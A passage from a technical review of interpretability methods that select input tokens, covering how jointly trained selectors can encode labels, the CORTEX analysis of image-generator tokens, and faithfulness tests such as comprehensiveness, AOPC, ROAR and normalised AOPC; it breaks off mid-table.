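Joint training has a serious loophole. Suppose a selector can keep only one patch of a picture, and the classes are duck, swan and coot. It could keep the top-left patch for every duck, the patch beside it for every swan, and the next one along for every coot. Even if all three patches showed plain sky, the predictor would quickly learn which position goes with which bird and could then give the right answer.

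In practice, selectors can encode the answer in their choice of tokens. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, trained L2X to keep one pixel out of 784 in pictures of handwritten digits, and its predictor still identified the digit 96.0% of the time. EVAL-X was trained separately on randomly masked pictures, so it could not learn the selector's code. Given the same selections, it was right 11.4% of the time, hardly better than guessing among ten digits.

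Jethani and colleagues also proved that this solution is optimal under common conditions. If the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many tokens as classes, keeping at most one token is optimal for a joint objective with a size penalty. The information bottleneck doesn't prevent this, and may even make it worse. A code for ten digits reveals only about 3.3 bits about the picture, but that is enough to predict the label. Selecting the pen strokes that show the digit would reveal more about the picture and so incur a larger penalty.

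A selector can also omit a token that determines which other tokens matter. For patients with chest pain, a blood test for troponin, a sign of heart injury, may determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more informative. The selector can use the troponin result to choose the more informative image, then keep only that image. The predictor can infer the result from the choice of image, but the explanation doesn't show that troponin played a part.

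Jethani and colleagues propose a remedy, REAL-X, which trains the predictor only on random masks so that it can't adapt to the selector's choices. The selector learns to keep tokens that help this predictor predict the label, with a penalty for each token it keeps.

| Method | Accuracy of the method's own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE, another jointly trained selector | 93.1% | 50.3% |
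| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

The comparison favours REAL-X because its predictor is trained in the same way as EVAL-X. The researchers also chose the smallest selections that kept accuracy within 5% of a network that saw the full picture, which encourages codes. But REAL-X also did better on artificial data with a known deciding token, selecting that token every time, while the jointly trained methods selected it between 24% and 62% of the time. Two radiologists who compared explanations of 50 chest X-rays gave REAL-X an average rank of 1.08 out of 4, and the next best method averaged 2.29.

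### Why random masks don't fully solve the problem

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a general definition of the problem. Let $E_v$ indicate whether the explanation selects exactly the tokens $v$. The explanation encodes the label if

$$y \not\perp E_v \mid x_v,$$

which means that knowing why these tokens were selected would help to predict the label even after reading them.

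The main example has three tokens, $a$, $b$ and $c$, each randomly 0 or 1. If $c$ is 1, the label matches $a$ 90% of the time, and if $c$ is 0, it matches $b$ 90% of the time. An explanation shows $a$ in the first case and $b$ in the second. Anyone who knows this rule can predict the label with 90% accuracy. A reader who sees only that $a$ is 1, without knowing the rule, can be just 70% confident that the label is 1, because the explanation never shows $c$.

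Two established tests, ROAR and FRESH, give this explanation the best possible score. As Puli and colleagues describe them, these tests check whether the tokens outside the selection still predict the label, and in this case those tokens don't. EVAL-X is better because it gives its highest score to an explanation that also shows $c$, but that explanation needs two tokens. If only one is allowed, the explanation that hides $c$ gets an average log-probability of −0.44, compared with −0.61 for always showing $a$ and −0.69 for always showing $c$.

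REAL-X has the same weakness when its size penalty is high, which is a risk for anyone who wants very short explanations. Adding $c$ to the selection raises the average log-probability from −0.44 to −0.33, so a penalty above about 0.12 per token favors leaving $c$ out.

Puli and colleagues developed another score, STRIPE-X, which measures the remaining dependence between the label and the choice of tokens. They prove that it ranks every explanation without encoding above all those that encode. This is useful for detecting encoding but a strange way to choose an explanation. Always selecting the top-left patch involves no encoding, so it would outrank a selection that shows most of the evidence but encodes a little.

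Encoding is harder to notice when the selected word looks relevant. In the review "My day was terrible, but the film was not great", an explanation method could use "not great" to classify the review as negative but select only "terrible", which suggests the right label but describes the writer's day. Puli and colleagues used STRIPE-X to find encoding in a language model's explanations of the sentiment of film reviews, so the problem isn't limited to models trained to select tokens.

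### When the wrong words predict the label

A selector can also learn to pick text that predicts the label but is about something else. Suppose aroma and taste ratings agree in 90% of beer reviews, and people describe taste so clearly that the predictor always infers the taste rating correctly. Keeping only the taste sentences then gives the right aroma rating 90% of the time. If the vaguer aroma sentences would give the right rating only 85% of the time, training favours the taste sentences. REAL-X does not prevent this, because a predictor trained on random masks learns the same correlation.

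Antognini and Faltings found signs of this when they removed parts of ConRAT. With ten-word passages, the full version was 89.6% accurate and had an F1 score of 26.9 against human annotations. Without the overlap penalty, accuracy rose to 91.1% but the F1 score fell to 18.4. Without the penalty on similar meanings, the figures were 90.9% and 17.0. The researchers attribute the higher accuracy to spurious correlations, though they didn't test this by changing the suspicious words. The lower agreement could also come partly from passages that repeat the same good evidence.

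Product reviews showed a similar pattern. A standard rationale model predicted the rating with 75.5% accuracy, and its selections had an F1 score of 23.8 against the annotations. InvRAT, which tries to rule out spurious words during training, was less accurate, at 71.5%, but had a higher F1 score of 32.4. Choosing by accuracy would therefore have favored the model whose selections matched the annotations less well. The standard model's selections may still be faithful, since its predictor sees only the selected words. If those words describe taste, the explanation correctly shows that the model predicts aroma from taste.

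### Pruning tokens by the concepts they cover

Engineers also select tokens to save computation. A model that answers questions about pictures may turn one picture into hundreds of tokens, many of them nearly identical. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantically Comprehensive Token Pruning in LVLMs via Maximizing Concept Coverage*, use a sparse autoencoder to list the concepts that each token activates. Their method, SCTS, repeatedly adds the token with the most concepts that the selection doesn't yet cover. If $t_p$ marks the concepts of token $p$ and $u_S$ those already covered, the gain is

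$$\Delta(p) = \lVert t_p\odot(1-u_S)\rVert_1.$$

Suppose one patch activates "sky", "cloud" and "blue", another activates "sky" and "cloud", and a third activates only "beak". Taking the two patches with the most concepts would select two patches of sky. SCTS takes the first patch, skips the second because it adds no new concept, and takes the third. It would also skip the other half of the beak if that half activated no further concept, which avoids the redundancy seen in the Shapley ranking.

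The penalty on redundancy works well for pruning. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, which uses 576 tokens per picture, SCTS preserved an average of 99.8% of the original performance across nine benchmarks when it kept 192 tokens, and 96.1% when it kept 64. When 89% of the tokens were removed from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy on questions about text in pictures was 71.0% with SCTS, 59.5% with random selection, and 58.1% with simply keeping the tokens that had the most concepts.

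Li and colleagues call their selection interpretable, and a user can see which concept each token was selected for. But the formula for the gain includes neither the question nor the answer. Each concept counts once, whether or not the model uses it, so sky counts as much as beak. The rule would select both for a question about the bird's species and for one about the weather.

High accuracy after pruning is also weak evidence that the model needed the particular tokens that remain. On POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether certain objects are in a picture, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 86.1 with all its tokens, 86.4 with the third that SCTS selected, and 83.8 with a random third. Pictures contain so much repetition that many different selections preserve most answers. Individual answers can also change while the average stays the same. Two versions of a model that each get 86% of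 yes-or-no questions right could disagree on as many as 28% of them.

SCTS also selects tokens inside the language model, after a vision network has mixed information between image patches. Explaining why the model answered "duck" would still require finding which of the 192 remaining tokens the answer depended on, and which parts of the photograph the information in those tokens came from.

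## How can class-specific tokens be separated from background in image generators?

An image generator takes a label such as "duck" as input and produces codebook tokens, so unlike a classifier, it has no score for "duck" that removing a token could lower. CORTEX (Yang et al., 2025) gets such a score by training a separate classifier to recover the label from the tokens. It is designed to avoid the lists full of sky and terrain that simple counting produces.

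### A classifier for token grids

In their main experiments, Yang and colleagues explain VQGAN, the generator from *Taming Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2020). The version they used has 16,384 codebook entries, each a vector of 256 numbers. They worked with generated pictures, which, unlike photographs, come with their exact tokens. They generated 1,350 pictures for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, with 1,000 per class for training, 300 for validation and 50 for testing.

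They then trained three classifiers, which they call information extractors, to predict the label from the grid of token vectors. The convolutional one was right 53.07% of the time, one with ResNet-style connections 51.43%, and a small transformer 48.71%. These figures are better than they look, because four standard image classifiers got only 55.6 to 59.0% of the test pictures right. Many of the pictures probably don't resemble their labels very closely.

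Yang and colleagues connect the extractor to the information bottleneck, because a classifier has to discard irrelevant information to predict well. However, they train it with an ordinary classification loss, which has no explicit penalty for keeping information about the input and so doesn't discourage the extractor from using background that helps to predict the label.

To score the tokens of a picture, CORTEX takes the gradient of the extractor's probability $f_i$ for class $i$ and averages it over noisy copies of the grid $E$, as SmoothGrad does. This gives 256 numbers for each position $p$, one per channel $k$, and the score is the largest absolute value among them:

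$$S_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N}\nabla_E f_i(E+\varepsilon_l), \qquad \text{score}_i(p) = \max_k |S_i(k,p)|.$$

A token with gradients of 0.02, −0.09 and 0.01 would score 0.09. A token that counts against "duck" can also score high, because the score uses the absolute value.

The gradient of a probability does deal with one kind of background. If $z_n$ is the extractor's raw score for class $n$, then

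$$\nabla f_i = f_i\Bigl(\nabla z_i - \sum_n f_n\,\nabla z_n\Bigr).$$

A change that raises every raw score equally has no effect, so content common to all classes that favours none of them tends to score low. The score of typical scenery depends on which classes are competing. If the extractor scores "duck" and "chicken" similarly, water can have a large gradient because it favours "duck". If the close candidates are "duck" and "swan", water raises both raw scores and its effect largely cancels out. Water is outside the object in both cases, but the extractor has no information about where the object is.

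### From 20 tokens per picture to 100 per class

CORTEX keeps the 20 highest-scoring tokens in each training picture. It then pools these lists for each class and keeps the 100 most frequent tokens. The comparison method takes the 100 most frequent tokens in the same pictures, without using scores.

The pooling step again favors tokens that occur often. Suppose one sky token fills 60 positions in a typical bird picture, each with a 10% chance of reaching the top 20, while a beak token fills two positions, each with a 90% chance. Sky then appears in the lists six times per picture on average, and the beak 1.8 times. Counting each token at most once per picture would hardly help. If the chances are independent, sky would still appear in 99.8% of the lists and the beak in 99%. The gradient has to suppress sky very strongly to keep it out of the final 100.

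Some of the tokens CORTEX selects clearly mark objects. In the published examples, one token repeatedly falls on the red crown of the black grouse, and another on the flame of a candle. The examples don't establish how many of the 100 tokens in a typical list mark objects like this.

### Masking the selected tokens

Yang and colleagues tested the selections by covering the corresponding patches in the finished pictures and running the four outside classifiers again. When they covered between 5 and 50 of the highest-scoring tokens in single pictures, the probability of the right class fell faster than when they covered random tokens. For whole classes, they covered every patch in a test picture whose token was on the class's list of 100.

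| Outside classifier | Accuracy before masking | Fall: convolutional extractor (42 patches) | Fall: ResNet-based extractor (41 patches) | Fall: transformer extractor (46 patches) | Fall: frequency (64 patches) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 55.6% | 45.4 | **45.5** | 42.4 | 42.2 |
| ResNet50 | 56.1% | 46.6 | **46.8** | 43.1 | 41.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 59.0% | 9.5 | **9.6** | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| ViT-B/32 | 58.0% | **36.0** | **36.0** | 32.7 | 33.2 |

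The falls are in percentage points, and the numbers of patches are averages out of 256. With the two better extractors, CORTEX caused larger falls than the frequency list while covering about a third fewer patches, which is evidence that its scores improve on raw frequency. With the transformer extractor, it caused slightly larger falls than the frequency list on the ResNets and slightly smaller ones on both vision transformers, though it also covered fewer patches.

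The size of the drops is harder to interpret. Jain and colleagues found that covering a quarter of a picture with black patches can make ResNet-50's answers largely irrelevant to the picture, and the frequency list covers exactly a quarter. ViT-B/16 handles missing regions better. Without the convolutional extractor's tokens, it still recognised 49.5% of the pictures, about five-sixths as many as before. For this classifier, at least, most predictions didn't need the tokens that CORTEX selected.

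ViT-B/32 lost far more accuracy than ViT-B/16, possibly because of its larger patches. At the usual input size, it divides an image into only 49 patches, and 42 scattered squares could damage nearly all of them.

Outside classifiers also can't reveal when the extractor has mistakenly selected typical scenery. Both the extractor and a classifier trained on photographs can learn to associate the sea with albatrosses, and covering the sea would then count as a success in the test.

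Raw frequency is also a weak baseline. The reported comparisons don't include lift, which corrects for tokens that are common everywhere and needs only the token counts that Yang and colleagues already had. A list of tokens ranked by lift might do as well as CORTEX, and the extractor would then be unnecessary for this purpose. Testing this would require comparing the two lists, with a minimum frequency to exclude rare tokens and with lengths adjusted so that both lists cover the same number of patches.

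### How far codebook tokens resemble words

A list of 100 tokens out of 16,384 is less selective than it sounds, because most entries in this kind of codebook are never used. *Global Context with Discrete Diffusion in Vector Quantised Modelling for Image Generation* (2021) counted only 976 effective entries, about 6%, in a VQGAN codebook of this size on ImageNet. *Scalable Training for Vector-Quantized Networks with 100% Codebook Utilization* (2025) reports nearly the same rate, 5.9%, for a codebook with the same dimensions as the one in the CORTEX experiments.

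Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2024) explain in *Scaling the Codebook Size of VQGAN to 100,000* that codebook entries start with random values, and each training step updates only the few that the current pictures use. These updates make those entries more useful to the network, so it uses them again, while the rest become less useful by comparison.

If the generator uses about 976 entries, the hundred that CORTEX selects for each class are roughly a tenth of the generator's working vocabulary. A hundred entries of average frequency would fill 26 of the 256 positions, but the convolutional extractor's list fills 42 and the frequency list fills 64. CORTEX therefore still favours common tokens, though some excess is expected because class-specific tokens are more common in pictures of their class.

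The analogy with stopwords is also imperfect. Chan, Corona and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing The Language of Visual Tokens*, compared the tokens of five image tokenisers with words in natural languages and found that single visual tokens were used much more evenly than words, with no small group dominating. This may partly explain why the frequency list did so well in the masking test. If no small group of tokens dominates every class, a list of the most frequent tokens has more room for tokens specific to one class.

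Chan and colleagues also checked whether tokens correspond to objects, using pictures labelled with the objects and parts they contain. For a VQGAN tokeniser with 1,024 entries, assigning each token to its most likely label was right 4.4% of the time for parts, 2.5% for whole objects and 1.6% for smaller details. These figures are low partly because the labels applied to whole pictures, which included tokens outside the labelled item. Pictures with the same part also didn't consistently contain the same tokens.

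Tokenisers learn to compress and reconstruct pictures, and this training doesn't require them to give the same object the same tokens. *Understand Before You Generate* (2025) shows that transforming a picture of an object can produce entirely different tokens. A list of tokens for "duck" could therefore miss a bill at an unusual angle. If the generator divides bills among 30 tokens and plain water among three, each bill token may be too rare to make the list, even if bills as a group score much higher than water.

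### Searching the whole codebook

CORTEX's second method doesn't start from the tokens in generated pictures of the class. It searches the codebook for a combination that the extractor will assign to the class, within an area that the user chooses. For 16 positions and 16,384 entries, there are about $10^{67}$ combinations, so it uses the Gumbel-Softmax approximation:

1. Give each position a probability for every codebook entry.
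2. Add random noise and pick one entry per position.
3. Run the extractor on the resulting grid.
4. Adjust the probabilities to lower the loss, and repeat from the second step.
5. At the end, keep the most probable entry for each position.

The loss is

$$\mathcal L = -f_i(E) + \alpha\lVert E\rVert_2^2,$$

where the first term rewards a high probability for the target class and the second discourages large vectors. To get a gradient from definite choices of tokens, the software uses the straight-through method, as EDUCE does.

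Yang and colleagues demonstrated the search by turning one bird into another. When they limited the search to the head, the beak gradually took on the shape and colour of the target species. They also ran a larger test on 500 generated pictures from ten bird classes, grouped into five pairs such as goldfinch and water ouzel. For each picture, the target was the other class in the pair, and the search could change a fixed block of 4 by 4 tokens.

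With the convolutional extractor, ResNet18's average probability for the original species fell from 0.795 to 0.505, and its probability for the target rose from 0.016 to 0.178. An alternative that adjusts the vectors freely and then rounds each to the nearest codebook entry gave 0.571 for the original and 0.143 for the target. Results were similar for the other outside classifiers, whose probabilities for the target rose by 0.11 to 0.17. Changing a sixteenth of the grid therefore had a substantial effect, but all four classifiers still assigned a higher average probability to the original species.

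The outside classifiers also responded, so the search did more than exploit quirks of one extractor. But both methods in the comparison use the same extractor, so the result mainly shows that choosing tokens directly works better than rounding afterwards. It would have been useful to compare the search with copying 16 tokens from a generated picture of the target species.

The search can also select tokens that the generator would never produce. It bypasses the part of VQGAN that predicts tokens from a label, and it considers all 16,384 entries, including those that VQGAN seldom or never uses. The extractor was trained on pictures generated by VQGAN, so its response to an unused entry is largely arbitrary. Limiting the search to entries that occur in the training pictures would avoid this problem, but it still wouldn't identify which combinations VQGAN uses for a goldfinch.

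### Counting tokens in pictures of doctors

For the study of doctors, Yang and colleagues switched to another generator, DALL-E mini, and used it to make 10,000 hospital pictures of black doctors and 10,000 of white doctors. They did the same for male and female doctors. Extractors trained on these pictures were 99.95% accurate for skin colour and 99.7% for gender. Because both prompts in a pair mention a hospital, much of the shared scenery should cancel out, so this design is better for removing common background than comparing 1,000 classes.

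For each group, CORTEX kept the ten tokens that appeared most often among each picture's top 5, 10 or 20. The researchers then counted these tokens in 2,000 pictures of "A doctor in the hospital". The counts per picture were as follows.

| Tokens kept per training picture | White | Black | Ratio | Male | Female | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.80 | 2.35 | 2.0 | 7.37 | 3.27 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 6.61 | 2.18 | 3.0 | 8.27 | 3.43 | 2.4 |
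| 20 | 8.55 | 2.32 | 3.7 | 5.65 | 3.45 | 1.6 |

The prominent claim that white-associated tokens appear nearly four times as often comes from the last row. Every row uses the same generator and prompt, so the ratio changes because the lists differ.

A larger problem is that the counts aren't adjusted for how common each set of tokens is overall. The "white" list might include a token for a pale wall that appears often in both groups of pictures but slightly more often in those of white doctors. That token would then raise the "white" count regardless of who is in the picture.

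The missing information is how often each list's tokens occur in the pictures with explicit prompts. Suppose the neutral pictures are a mixture of the two kinds, and the "white" tokens occur $a$ times in an average picture of a white doctor and $b$ times in one of a black doctor. If $c$ is the count for the neutral prompt, the share of white doctors is

$$w = \frac{c-b}{a-b}.$$

With $c=8.55$, rates of 9 and 2 would give a share of 94%, while rates of 9 and 8 would give 55%. The same count could therefore reflect a strong bias or hardly any. Yang and colleagues don't report these rates.

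The paper also reports Cliff's $\delta$, a measure of how often one count exceeds the other, as 0.456 for colour. By the usual definition, the "white" count would be higher in about 73% of random pairs, with ties counting as half. The formula printed in the paper subtracts one half from that proportion without doubling the result, so 0.456 would instead mean about 96%. Either way, a set of generally common tokens would also produce a high $\delta$, which is the same problem the counts have.

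Classifying the 2,000 neutral pictures would have been simpler, especially with an extractor that is 99.95% accurate on the prompted ones. *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024) classifies pictures from another generator, SDXL, with 10,000 for each of 32 professions. Men made up at least 90% of the doctors. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) found that all the doctors generated by SDXL and Stable Cascade were male, as were 88% of Emu's. These are different generators, but the results make a bias in DALL-E mini plausible, and Yang and colleagues say that its neutral prompt consistently produced white male doctors. The token counts may correctly show which group appears more often, but a ratio of 3.7 doesn't mean that white doctors appear 3.7 times as often.

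### Testing the generator itself

The experiments support the claim that an extractor can find tokens that help to recognise a concept. This is narrower than Yang and colleagues' claim, in a summary for general readers, that CORTEX identifies the tokens most important for generating the concept. The masking begins after VQGAN has finished the picture, so covering a patch can't affect what VQGAN does. Replacing the convolutional extractor with the transformer one also changes the explanation, although the generator is the same.

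Recognising a picture and generating it can depend on different tokens. *Group Critical-token Policy Optimization for Autoregressive Image Generation* (2025) describes an experiment that added noise to tokens while a generator was producing a picture. Disturbing the first 58 tokens changed the overall structure, while disturbing 58 in the middle changed only local details. Autoregressive generators often work row by row from the top, where a bird picture usually shows sky. Sky tokens may therefore influence everything generated after them, even if they don't help distinguish a bird from an aeroplane.

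CORTEX's list of 100 tokens for "duck" could be tested directly by blocking the generator from using them and checking whether it can still produce a recognisable duck. The control would be to block 100 other tokens that are equally common in duck pictures.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models*, do intervene during generation, though they select places in the network instead of codebook entries. Their method, LoCo, applies to newer generators that predict a coarse grid first and then add finer ones. For a prompt such as "The Batman walking in a snowy forest", it measures how much the words for the concept contribute at each layer, scale and position:

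$$\text{score}_{\ell,s,p} = \Bigl\lVert\Bigl[\sum_{j\in I} A^{1}_{pj}v^{1}_j;\;\dots;\;\sum_{j\in I} A^{H}_{pj}v^{H}_j\Bigr]\Bigr\rVert_2.$$

Here $I$ is the set of words for the concept, and each of the $H$ attention heads has its own weights $A$ and value vectors $v$ at that layer and scale. Including the value vectors prevents a word from scoring high on attention alone. LoCo averages the scores over many prompts and selects the 5% of places with the highest averages. It replaces the text input at those places with that of a neutral prompt, "a person walking in a snowy forest", while the rest of the network still receives the original.

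On 4,703 prompts from a standard safety test, this reduced detections of nudity in Infinity-8B's pictures from 211 to 55. An outside detector judged these pictures too, but here the intervention happened before the generator had finished, so the result is evidence about the generator. The intervention also affected pictures made from ordinary captions, raising their FID, a standard measure of distance from real photographs, from 29.3 to 52.4. Fine-tuning the model only at the selected places kept FID at 29.9 and reduced detections to 75.

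LoCo doesn't cite CORTEX or test its lists. Its results suggest that a token's place in the generation order matters, since 94.7% of the concept signals it intercepted were in the first two coarse grids, before any fine detail existed. VQGAN has no coarse grids, but something similar could happen there if the label and the first few rows largely determine what the picture will show. A beak token would then reliably indicate that the generator is drawing a bird but have little influence on whether it does.

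## How is the faithfulness of a selection tested?

Blocking a generator from using certain tokens would directly test whether it needs them. Researchers test selections for classifiers in a similar way, by removing either the selected tokens or all the others and running the model again. The result is easy to calculate, but besides the selection it can also depend on things such as what replaces the removed tokens, the number of tokens, and how the model combines them.

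### Removing the selection or keeping only the selection

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, defined two scores that are now widely used. Let $f(x)$ be the model's probability for the label it predicted, $f(x_{\setminus R})$ its probability for the same label after the selection $R$ is removed, and $f(x_R)$ its probability when only $R$ is kept. Then

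$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus R}), \qquad \text{sufficiency score} = f(x) - f(x_R).$$

A good selection has a high comprehensiveness score, which means the model needed the selected tokens, and a low sufficiency score, which means those tokens were nearly enough by themselves. Suppose a classifier gives a review a 0.90 probability of being positive, and two methods select different words.

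| Selection | Probability without it | Probability with it alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.55 | **0.10** |
| B | 0.20 | 0.60 | **0.70** | 0.30 |

B is better on comprehensiveness, and A is better on sufficiency. Selecting only "not" from "not bad" could produce a pattern like B's, because "not" is necessary but not sufficient for the prediction.

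Sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores can both be negative. On yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, selections by LIME had an average sufficiency score of −0.154, so the model was on average more confident with the selected text alone than with the whole passage. Negative comprehensiveness means that removing the selection made the model more confident, which is unexpected if the selection was the reason for the prediction.

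DeYoung and colleagues turn attribution scores into selections before testing them. One option is to keep as many tokens as people marked on average in the dataset. Another is to test the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens and average the results. The averages for film reviews were as follows.

| Method | Agreement with human annotations | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency score |
|---|---|---|---|
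| Attention | **0.417** | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | **0.187** | **0.093** |

LIME agreed least with people but did best on both tests of faithfulness. Gradients did better than attention on comprehensiveness but worse on sufficiency, so the reversal in the invented example also occurs in practice, though the differences here are small. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) adds that even words marked by people may score poorly on these tests. Such scores don't indicate a flaw in the tests, because these words are plausible but not always faithful.

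### Deletion and insertion curves

A single selection doesn't test the order of the tokens inside it. A deletion curve does, by removing tokens one at a time, starting with the most important, and recording the model's score after each removal. If $r_1,\dots,r_N$ is the ranking, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is the average fall:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[f(x) - f(x_{\setminus\{r_1,\dots,r_i\}})\bigr].$$

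An insertion curve shows the model's score as tokens are restored to an empty or blurred input, in the same order used for deletion. If the ranking is good, the deletion curve falls early and the insertion curve rises early.

In the earlier bird classifier, either half of the beak adds 0.7 to the score, the other half then adds nothing, and the reeds add 0.3. The three possible kinds of ranking give these results:

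| Ranking | Scores during deletion | AOPC | Scores during insertion | Average during insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left half, right half, reeds | 1.0, 0.3, 0 | **0.57** | 0.7, 0.7, 1.0 | 0.80 |
| Reeds, left half, right half | 0.7, 0.7, 0 | 0.53 | 0.3, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.77 |
| Left half, reeds, right half | 1.0, 0.7, 0 | 0.43 | 0.7, 1.0, 1.0 | **0.90** |

The ranking that does best on deletion puts both halves of the beak first, because the score hardly falls until both are gone. On insertion, it is better to put one half first and the reeds second, because the other half would only duplicate the first. The ranking that does best on insertion does worst on deletion, although both tests use the same model, picture and filler.

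*Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) proposed removing the tokens in two orders, most relevant first and least relevant first, and measuring the area between the two curves. A ranking scores well if it destroys the evidence quickly in the first order and preserves it in the second. But when tokens are redundant, no ranking can do both well. For the bird picture, the largest average gap between the curves is only 0.03.

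### Predicting the size of each change

Comprehensiveness and deletion curves use only the order of attribution scores. Infidelity also tests their size. It treats the scores $\phi$ as a prediction of how much the output will fall when an amount $I$ is subtracted from the input, and measures the average squared error:

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb E_I\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^{\mathsf T} I - [f(x) - f(x-I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

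Lower infidelity is better, but the value depends on which changes the tester tries. If the tester hides one patch of the bird picture at a time, occlusion scores have an infidelity of 0, because they are defined as the effects of those changes. Shapley values predict a fall of 0.35 for each half of the beak when the actual fall is 0, so their infidelity is 0.08. If the tester hides all three patches together, Shapley values correctly predict a fall of 1, while occlusion scores predict 0.3 and have an infidelity of 0.49. Infidelity can't be used to test a selection without scores, because such a selection doesn't predict how much the output will fall.

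### Removing and retraining

All these tests give the model inputs with missing parts, and the model's score may fall because the inputs look strange to it. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a way around this called remove-and-retrain, or ROAR:

1. Use the attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test picture.
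2. Replace the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training pictures.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures. A larger fall means a better ranking.

The new network is trained on pictures with grey pixels, so the altered test pictures resemble its training data. Hooker and colleagues measured how much this matters by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures. The accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a network retrained on such pictures reached 63.53%. Most of the original fall therefore came from the difference between the altered pictures and the network's training data, rather than from lost information.

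The researchers then applied ROAR to 18 versions of attribution methods on three collections of photographs, training five networks for each setting. Removing the pixels that plain gradients or integrated gradients ranked highest lowered accuracy no more than removing random ones, and SmoothGrad did no better. Much better results came from SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the gradients from noisy copies of the image before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance. Squaring without averaging over noisy copies helped only slightly, and the researchers couldn't explain why the combination worked so well.

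Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the objection that ROAR explains one network and tests another, but they argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. *GANMEX* (2020) treats ROAR more as an indicator of which features matter in the dataset, whereas AOPC measures one particular model.

The difference is large when the data contain redundant evidence. Suppose a network recognises birds only by their beaks, in a collection where nearly all the birds stand among reeds. A faithful explanation selects the beak. After the beaks are removed from every training picture, a new network can still be accurate by learning to use the reeds, so ROAR gives the faithful explanation a low score.

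Hooker and colleagues' own demonstration on artificial data has a similar problem. They generated inputs with 16 features by the formula

$$\mathbf x = \frac{\mathbf a z}{10} + \mathbf d\,\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol\epsilon}{10},$$

where the label depends on whether $z$ is positive, and $\eta$ and $\boldsymbol\epsilon$ are noise. Only four entries of $\mathbf a$ are nonzero, so only four features contain any signal. The researchers then removed the other twelve first, as the worst possible ranking would. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made this ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until those twelve features, 75% of the total, were gone. They concluded that only ROAR had recognised a bad ranking.

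But all 16 features share the noise $\eta$, so a linear model fitted to all of them can use the twelve features without signal to estimate that noise and subtract it from the other four. The original model's accuracy fell partly because it was using those twelve features, whereas the retrained model could cancel the noise with the remaining four alone. ROAR correctly showed that the task doesn't require the twelve features, while the test without retraining correctly showed that this particular model depended on them.

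ROAR is therefore better suited to finding out where a dataset contains information about the label than to auditing a particular model.

### Comparing curves from different models

Researchers also use deletion scores to argue that one model is easier to explain faithfully than another. In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) found eleven studies at leading conferences that made this comparison, and showed that it can fail even when the explanations are perfect.

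The simplest example has two linear models with four inputs, all set to 1. The first model's weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second's are 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Both models output 1, and each model's weights are the correct attribution scores. Removing the inputs one at a time, largest weight first, lowers the first model's output by a total of 0.4, then 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. For the second model, the average is 0.90. This average is higher only because the second model relies on fewer inputs.

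AOPC also depends on how a model combines its inputs. In their example, the best possible AOPC is 0.60 for a model that needs only one input from each of two pairs, as with the halves of the beak. For a model that needs both inputs from each pair, the worst possible AOPC is 0.65, so its worst ranking scores higher than the first model's best.

Edin and colleagues therefore rescale each score by the lowest and highest AOPC that any ranking could achieve for that model and input:

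$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{lowest}}{\text{highest} - \text{lowest}}.$$

An exact search for these limits has to try every order of the tokens. Twelve words have about 479 million possible orders, so the researchers use a beam search for longer texts. This extends only the few most promising orders at each step. The beam search took about ten minutes for a text of 512 tokens, and one dataset of news articles required a beam 200 times as wide as the other datasets did.

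On short restaurant and business reviews, the highest possible AOPC averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. A score of 0.25 is close to the maximum for the first model and far below it for the second. Across twelve language models and five datasets, normalising the scores often changed which model scored higher. On the news articles, the rank correlation between the models' comprehensiveness before and after normalising was only 0.25. The ranking of attribution methods within a model changed much less, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.99 for comprehensiveness, so someone comparing two methods on the same model can usually skip the extra computation that normalising requires.

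Normalising makes the scores comparable, but deletion and insertion can still conflict. In the bird example, the ranking that puts one half of the beak first, the reeds second and the other half of the beak third gets a normalised AOPC of 0, the worst possible score, even though it is the best possible ranking for insertion.

### Which test fits the purpose?

Shanklin and colleagues argue that researchers should expect such conflicts. They break each test of a fixed model into three components: the comparisons, which are the altered inputs the tester tries; the assessment, which is the rule for which response counts in the explanation's favour; and the aggregation, which combines the results into one number, usually by averaging. Comprehensiveness and AOPC, for example, use the same assessment, a fall in the score, but comprehensiveness uses one altered input and AOPC uses a series.

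They describe eight tests in this way and sort them into three groups. They leave out ROAR because it changes the model as well as the input.

| Group | Tests | What counts in the explanation's favour |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | Infidelity, faithfulness correlation | Attribution scores predict or track the changes in output |
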